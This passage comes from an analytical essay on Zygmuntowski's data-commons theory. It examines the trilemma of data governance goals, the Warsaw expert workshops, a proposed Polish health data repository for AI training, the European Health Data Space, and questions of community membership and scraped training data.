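In a hypothetical case, a company wants a million hospital scans to train a model that detects eye disease. Under extractivism, the health ministry hands over the scans without asking patients, and public hospitals get the finished model cheaply. Under ownership, each patient decides whether to sell their scans. The company gets them mostly from people who need the money, so the model may work less well for everyone else. Under sovereignty, a public body lets a university train the model and gives it to every hospital, but allows no commercial product.

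The sovereignty option shows that "economic value" is ambiguous. Zygmuntowski defines it broadly, as the power of data to improve the use of resources and support innovation. By that definition, a free model that saves doctors' time and patients' sight creates a great deal of value, even though no company profits from it. Sovereignty clearly works against private revenue, but it works against value in his sense only if fewer or worse models follow because companies have less reason to invest. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about investment that does not follow from the triangle.

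The Royal Free's deal with DeepMind is also hard to place. It could count as extractivism, because a public body and a company cooperated at the expense of patients' privacy. But Zygmuntowski and colleagues also complain that much of the value went to the company, so by their account the deal served the public interest badly too, which puts it near the economic corner and away from the edge.

Better design can sometimes ease the conflict. The hospital could keep the scans on its own computers and have the company send its training program there, an approach Zygmuntowski and colleagues recommend. Patients would gain privacy, and the company could still train its model. Other conflicts would remain. If patients are allowed to refuse and many older people do, the model may be less accurate for older people. Nor can any technique settle what the company should pay.

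Zygmuntowski's trilemma is looser than those in economics, where the word means that three things cannot all hold at once. For example, a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent monetary policy. Zygmuntowski offers no comparable proof that his three goals are incompatible. He calls his model a heuristic and leaves open how far the goals conflict and whether a good arrangement could advance all three. The model works well as a checklist of goals that a proposal may sacrifice.

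### Why the community should choose

Zygmuntowski concludes that the affected community should use a data commons to decide how to balance the three goals, through debate, votes by representatives or direct use of its rights over data. He regards all three goals as legitimate, so he does not think an expert can simply rank them. Individuals cannot settle the balance by consenting one at a time, because many of the harms fall on whole groups. The right balance also depends, in his view, on the type of data, the community and the needs of the moment. He draws on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that politics cannot remove conflicts of value but can give people a democratic way to fight them out.

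This is a good argument for giving affected people a say, but a weaker one for preferring a data commons to a parliament, which also represents them. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski contrast community choice with writing the "right" choice into law, but Purtova and van Maanen think the state is often better placed to act, especially where fundamental rights are at stake or a problem extends beyond a small community. Van Maanen, Ducuing and Fia (2024), in *Data commons*, similarly warn against using commons to make up for failures of public regulation.

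Rights are a particular difficulty because they exist partly to protect people from majorities. If the eye patients vote to share their scans with an insurer, Bartek could vote against it and still lose his privacy. In the most defensible version of Zygmuntowski's view, the law sets minimum protections that no vote can remove, and the community decides what to do beyond them. The 2021 article points toward this version by calling for European rights to guide the rules on access. It still leaves open who belongs to the community and whether people choose better together than alone.

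### The Warsaw workshops

Zygmuntowski's evidence on group choice comes from two rounds of two-day workshops at the Chancellery of the Prime Minister in Warsaw in April 2022. The workshops involved 31 experts in total, from central and local government, executive agencies, think tanks, start-ups and universities. Instrat, the think tank he co-founded, led the wider project.

The experts ranked 21 factors that might be critical to building a data commons, without being told what "success" meant. Fifteen factors came from Iryna Susha's 2020 study of data collaboratives, and Zygmuntowski added the rest from other research and from the trilemma. The experts spent the first day on presentations and a group analysis of the barriers to sharing. On the second day, each expert ranked the factors in a mobile app, giving 21 points to the most important and 1 to the least. They then saw a summary of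 the results, discussed it and ranked the factors again. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of the group.

Data quality ranked first in the final ranking, followed by trust in the institution, protection of data and rights, a legal mandate to share data, and acting in the public interest. An economic value proposition came ninth. Collective governance, which defines a data commons in Zygmuntowski's 2023 article, came only thirteenth.

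Zygmuntowski reports that resource factors were the most important category, with 31% of all points, compared with 28% for trust factors and 24% for organisational factors. But a category's share depends on how many factors it contains. The three goals of the trilemma form a fourth category, which is half the size of the others and must have received the remaining 17%. The last two columns below correct for category size.

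| Category | Factors | Share of points | Share if all factors scored equally | Average score per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 6 | 31% | 29% | 11.9 |
| Trust | 6 | 28% | 29% | 10.8 |
| Organisation | 6 | 24% | 29% | 9.2 |
| Trilemma goals | 3 | 17% | 14% | 13.1 |

The goals scored highest on average per factor, which supports Zygmuntowski's case more than the figures he emphasises. The categories are also debatable. He counts the legal mandate to share data as a resource, and moving that one high-scoring factor to another category would noticeably change each category's share.

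Discussion changed the scores of some factors substantially. Common terminology lost about half its score, perhaps because the experts found that they could understand one another. Data quality and institutional trust, already near the top, gained considerably. The economic value proposition, the lowest-scoring of the three goals, also rose, while rights and the public interest barely changed. Zygmuntowski takes the higher score for economic value as a sign that discussion corrected an imbalance, and concludes that collective deliberation improves decisions in a way that individual data management is unlikely to match.

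The workshops cannot support that conclusion. They had no comparison group, such as experts who ranked the factors twice without talking, so some of the change may have come from second thoughts or from seeing the group's scores. They also had no independent measure of a good ranking, so we cannot tell whether a higher score for economic value was an improvement. The participants were invited experts answering a general question, whereas Zygmuntowski's theory is about people making decisions about their own data. A better test would randomly assign some patients to discuss a real request for their records and others to decide alone, then check later which group better understood its choices and was more likely to still agree with them.

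Zygmuntowski is more cautious about the study's other limits. He calls it exploratory and its results preliminary, and notes that it had few participants, who may not have represented their fields or organisations well. They gave their opinions before any pilot had begun, and none was speaking from experience of an existing data commons project. He leaves the question of whether the results apply to existing data commons to further research.

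## The institutions proposed, and how they would handle data for AI

In the 2021 article, the primer and the report for the Polish government, Zygmuntowski and his co-authors outline how a data commons would work. The Polish report is detailed enough to trace the steps an AI company would go through.

### A public custodian that shares control

The public custodian in the 2021 design sets and enforces the rules for sharing data, and invites or orders other organisations to take part. Zygmuntowski and colleagues cite a 2016 French law as a precedent for such orders. The law obliges companies to open certain data of public interest, such as commercial data needed for official statistics. The parties that supply and use the data also take part in governance and try to reach consensus on strategic decisions.

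The design adapts five of the principles that Ostrom drew from successful fisheries and pastures. Secure computing would set clear boundaries by stopping data from leaking out. Licences would match benefits to costs by returning some of the gains to the public, and shared governance would provide collective choice. For monitoring, the custodian would audit how users access the data and require an algorithmic impact assessment, a study of how an algorithm is likely to affect people. The graduated sanctions would be a list of banned users and fines that rise with the seriousness of the offence.

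The design leaves out three of Ostrom's eight principles: cheap ways of settling disputes, layers of organisation for large systems, and outside authorities' respect for users' right to make their own rules. The last omission is odd, since Zygmuntowski and colleagues report that failure to recognise this right contributed to conflict when scientists shared data. Users of a public data commons need this principle more than fishers do, because the government that could override their rules is also the custodian of the commons. Zygmuntowski and colleagues do see the danger, and expect shared governance to stop any dominant organisation, public or private, from rigging the system.

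### Nine principles in place of Ostrom's

A year later, in the primer, Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski set Ostrom's principles aside because they wanted rules that fit the characteristics of data. They proposed nine principles under three pillars.

| Pillar | Principle | Meaning in practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Stewarding access** | Sharing framework | Legal routes for data into the commons and out to users |
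| | Permission interface | A system that identifies applicants, records their requests and assesses the impact |
| | Privacy-enhancing technologies | Techniques that allow analysis while protecting the people in the data |
| **Collective governance** | Defined community | A decision about who holds the collective rights |
| | Trusted institution | A steward with its own funding, independent of market and state pressure |
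| | Democratic control | Councils, citizens' panels, random selection or votes |
| **Public value** | Mission | Priority for socially useful purposes |
| | Common wealth licensing | Licences under which users share products and revenue with the commons and society |
| | Data literacy | Help for people and organisations that could not otherwise use the data |

The new list is not much more specific to any kind of data than the old one. Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski accept that health data and shipping data need different treatment, but they leave those differences for later and offer principles for every data commons. The list usefully adds licensing and literacy, but it covers sanctions in less detail than before, with only a brief mention under the permission interface, and still leaves out how to settle disputes.

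The primer's idea of a data commons includes even voluntary agreements between companies and public bodies. Zygmuntowski's narrower 2023 definition requires collective governance, so it would exclude an arrangement in which trustees licensed patients' records to an AI company without asking the patients, even if the terms were good.

### An AI developer at the Polish health repository

In the Polish report, Wawrzyniak and colleagues call their version a shared data repository, a trusted institution that shares data in the common interest. They propose two pilots. In the industrial and farm data pilot, companies would join voluntarily and keep their own data, in return for a share of the benefits. The health pilot relies much more on compulsion. Suppose the company from the earlier example applies to the health pilot for a million scans to train a model that detects eye disease.

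Public hospitals and private clinics would supply the scans, while insurers, pharmacies and the makers of health apps would supply other data. The report recommends a legal duty to put data into the repository, which the workshop experts ranked first among the success factors for health data. Without it, a private clinic could withhold its scans. The duty alone would not make records usable, however. According to figures the report cites from Poland's eHealth Centre, the state agency for digital health, 68% of medical institutions had software for keeping electronic records, but 93% of respondents preferred to exchange information on paper. Hospitals also used different methods to determine blood groups. The report therefore suggests starting with data that are easier to share, including medical images.

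Patients would be included by default but could opt out, a model the report takes from Finland. This would need a new law. Polish law at the time let universities and research institutes use medical records for scientific purposes if names were removed, but it did not extend this permission to private companies. The report proposes widening the list of permitted users and purposes. Opting out would keep Bartek's scan out of the training set, but the model could still predict his eye disease from what it had learned about people like him.

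The company would then apply to the eHealth Centre, the most likely operator of the repository. It would have to disclose its purpose and accept the repository's rules on ethics and reciprocity, and the effects of its algorithm would be assessed. A supervisory board would decide the terms of access. Its members would include the Patient Ombudsman, the professional bodies of health workers, patients' organisations, and legal and digital economy groups, along with some people chosen at random. The report recommends setting up this board before any further binding decisions are made. It does not specify how many members would be chosen at random, so they could be anything from a token presence to a majority.

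If the board's terms allowed it, the company would send its program to run inside the repository and receive only the results. Wawrzyniak and colleagues take this idea, "move algorithm to data", from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The repository would check the program for bias and privacy breaches, and return only combined answers that nobody could use to identify a patient. Any answer about a particular person would need that person's informed consent.

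This works well for a question such as how many diabetics over 60 have damaged retinas, but less well when the result is a trained model. Models can memorise parts of the scans they are trained on, so patient information may leave with the model. The repository could keep the model and let the company send it questions, but then the company would have no product to install in a clinic. It could also use differential privacy, which the report recommends. This technique adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the outcome, but in training it can make a model less accurate, especially for rare diseases. A repository meant for AI needs a rule about which models may leave, and the report does not provide one.

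The company would pay more than a university, because the report proposes lower fees for research and other non-commercial work. It would also have to publish its results or share them under other rules that protect the public interest. Wawrzyniak and colleagues leave open how far the company could commercialise those results, and whether companies from outside Poland or the EU could apply.

The fee also complicates the case against commodification. The 2021 article approvingly quotes the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who asks why a public repository should not own the public's data and sell them to the technology giants. The public would gain better terms and some control over how the data are used, but the data would still be sold, so the arrangement would be closer to a well-regulated market than the rhetoric about ending commodification suggests.

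All of this is a proposal. The report recommends that the state fund the pilot in full, and it includes no results from a working repository.

### Finland and the European Health Data Space

The Polish plan most closely resembles permit authorities. Its examples include Findata, the Finnish authority that grants permits to reuse health and social records. In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation that creates a similar system for all its members, the European Health Data Space.

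The regulation as adopted requires hospitals and other holders to supply health data for approved purposes, and each member state must have a health data access body to issue permits. Users work in a secure environment and may take out only results that do not identify anyone. Training AI systems for health care can qualify as an approved purpose. The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to change people's insurance premiums, so the insurer that raised premiums across a housing estate could not use this source. People can opt out, although national law may still let public bodies use their data for some important purposes. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and those for certain kinds of data, including genomes, apply from March 2031.

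An eye-disease company would therefore find much of the Polish design in European law, including the duty to share, the opt-out and the secure environment. The European Commission proposed the law in May 2022, before the primer and the Polish report came out, and the primer cites the proposal, so the overlap does not show that Zygmuntowski influenced the law. His version adds the board, while the regulation does not give patients a vote on permits or the rules behind them.

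Outside health, European law on compulsory sharing is weaker. The Data Act, most of which began to apply in September 2025, lets public bodies that can show an exceptional need demand data from companies. Two months later the Commission proposed limiting this power to public emergencies. Both versions fall well short of the standing duty to share that Zygmuntowski and his co-authors have in mind.

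### Abuse by the state

A national store of medical records would be very useful to a government that wanted to watch its citizens. Poles had reason to consider this risk after a recent government regulation required medical providers to record pregnancies in the national medical information system. Wawrzyniak and colleagues consider the reasons for the regulation legitimate, since a doctor who knows that a patient is pregnant can prescribe safer drugs. But Poland's constitutional court had recently abolished the legal ground for nearly all the country's lawful abortions, and many people suspected that the regulation's purpose was control.

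The report also cites a survey by the Polish Economic Institute in which only 45.2% of respondents were ready to share data on their health habits for a public prevention programme. The survey did not ask about AI or the proposed repository. Many people who say no to an interviewer would never fill in an opt-out form, so default inclusion would probably cover many who would have refused if asked. If the most worried patients did opt out, the data might be worst where trust was lowest, for example on pregnancy.

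The authors reply that shared management would reduce the risk of abuse and gradually restore trust. The board would represent society in decisions about access, and a tamper-resistant public register would record every permission.

This would help against a ministry that applied for data it should not have, but a determined government would bypass the application process. The pregnancy register came about by regulation, and a parliament could order the repository to give records to prosecutors, or change the law on who sits on the board. Patients would be safer if a law that courts could enforce banned police and prosecutors from using the repository, and if records were spread across many hospitals so that there was no single store to seize. The report does recommend a partly distributed system. However, its firmest advice about surveillance is to prefer European cloud providers because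 of United States laws, and using those providers would not protect Polish patients from Polish prosecutors.

The state already holds many of these records through the National Health Fund. A board with real powers would improve on the current arrangement, even if a hostile parliament could abolish it.

### Who is the community?

Someone has to decide whom a board represents, and Tarkowski and Zygmuntowski admit that this is difficult for digital data. Fia and van Maanen (2025), in *Through thick and thin*, object that the primer makes community central without defining it.

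They place communities on a spectrum from thick to thin, borrowed from Taylor Dotson, a scholar of networks. In a thick community, people know one another, help without expecting an immediate return, and share a view of how to live. Their clearest case is Māori campaigns for control of data about Māori people. In a thin community, contracts tie members together, and members rely on representatives and courts. Companies that pool data are usually at the thin end.

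Fia and van Maanen warn against "community-washing", in which policymakers assume that a loosely connected group has the trust and solidarity of a close-knit one. Their example is Sidewalk Toronto, a planned high-tech district whose data scheme failed, in their view, because it assumed that people across the city had the same interests. Talk of a single community can also hide minorities within it. They also see a paradox in experts designing other people's self-government, and they count the 2021 article among such proposals.

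The last objection is weaker than it sounds. Fia and van Maanen also describe a debate in which Ostrom argued that a government can start a commons and a sense of community may grow later, though she thought long-term success needed some shared understanding. The Polish plan at least sets up the board first and lets it decide many of the rules.

The charge of community-washing is harder to answer. Poland's patients have only weak ties to one another, and choosing some board members by lot makes the board more representative without strengthening those ties. Strangers can work well together, as they do on juries, but they need enforceable rights and independent courts more than appeals to solidarity. A national repository designed this way would look much like a public agency with a strong lay board. The word "commons" better suits a smaller group, such as people with the same rare eye disease,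 who might reasonably want more say over eye scans than patients in general.

It is also unclear whether Bartek is a member. If membership depends on contributing data, he lost it when he opted out. But the model still makes predictions about people like him, so he remains a member if being affected is enough. Zygmuntowski's argument about group harm supports the second answer, which could also make members of people in other countries where hospitals use the model.

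### Text and images that developers have already copied

Generative models, which produce text and images, learned largely from material that developers copied from the web, where no custodian controlled access to it. An illustrator whose pictures were copied years ago cannot now withhold them, as a hospital can withhold its scans.

Zygmuntowski says little about this case. His 2023 article discusses the artists' lawsuit over image generators but does not explain how a data commons would settle such a conflict. The 2021 article warns that large companies have taken over or bought into projects built on open sharing, as when Microsoft bought the code-hosting site GitHub. Yet the primer lists open access commons, where nobody needs to monitor access, among its models, even though much of what developers scraped was open in this way.

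Most of the repository's mechanisms fail in this case. The illustrator could opt out of future collections, but that would not remove her pictures from a model that a company has already trained. The repository cannot make the company send its algorithm to the data when the company has its own copy. A ban from the repository would not deter a developer who never needed its permission. Common wealth licensing might get her a share of the revenue, but only where the law requires developers to have a licence. Her remedies therefore lie mostly in copyright law and in rules on models that already exist, though a commons could help her bargain or sue alongside others.

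A data commons would have more power over material that developers still want. *Sovereign data commons and public data infrastructure* (Keller and Singh, 2026), a policy brief for Open Future, proposes public storage for digitised books, research, administrative records and language data. Anyone could open individual items, and researchers would keep free access. A company that wanted the whole collection to train AI might have to accept conditions or pay towards the upkeep. The storage would be spread across institutions and countries. Keller and Singh expect it to cost tens of millions of euros a year, have a core staff of about 20, and operate at full scale from 2031.

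The proposal restricts bulk delivery, which is sensible because the institutions can withhold it. A developer could still try to collect the items one by one, so the public service would have to be more complete or convenient than scraping. This is achievable for scanned books that a library has never put online, but not for photographs that are already in every large training set.

The brief uses the same three pillars as the primer, which Open Future also published. But it does not cite Zygmuntowski, and the shared wording is not enough to credit him with the proposal. It also proposes a narrower form of democracy than he does. Institutions that contribute data would have governing rights in proportion to their participation, while civil society "might" have representatives. The illustrator would depend on a library choosing to represent her.

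European policy is moving partly in this direction. In its Data Union Strategy of November 2025, the Commission aims to make more public data available for AI. A related package of proposals would let public bodies treat very large companies differently from other users, which would make it easier to charge those companies more. But the Commission also wants mature data spaces, the EU's shared systems for exchanging data within a sector, to move to market-driven models. Keller and Singh object that markets will not maintain data whose main value is to the public.

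Funding may determine who gets access to shared data before governance rules do. Krewer (2025), in *From Open Access to Collective Governance*, finds that European policy on shared digital resources has moved over two decades from promoting openness towards collective management, but that funding is still fragmented and often short-term. Keller and Singh describe the effect on museums and libraries that used project grants to digitise their collections and then could not afford to store the digital copies. Some have accepted storage from commercial providers and given them preferential or exclusive access in return.
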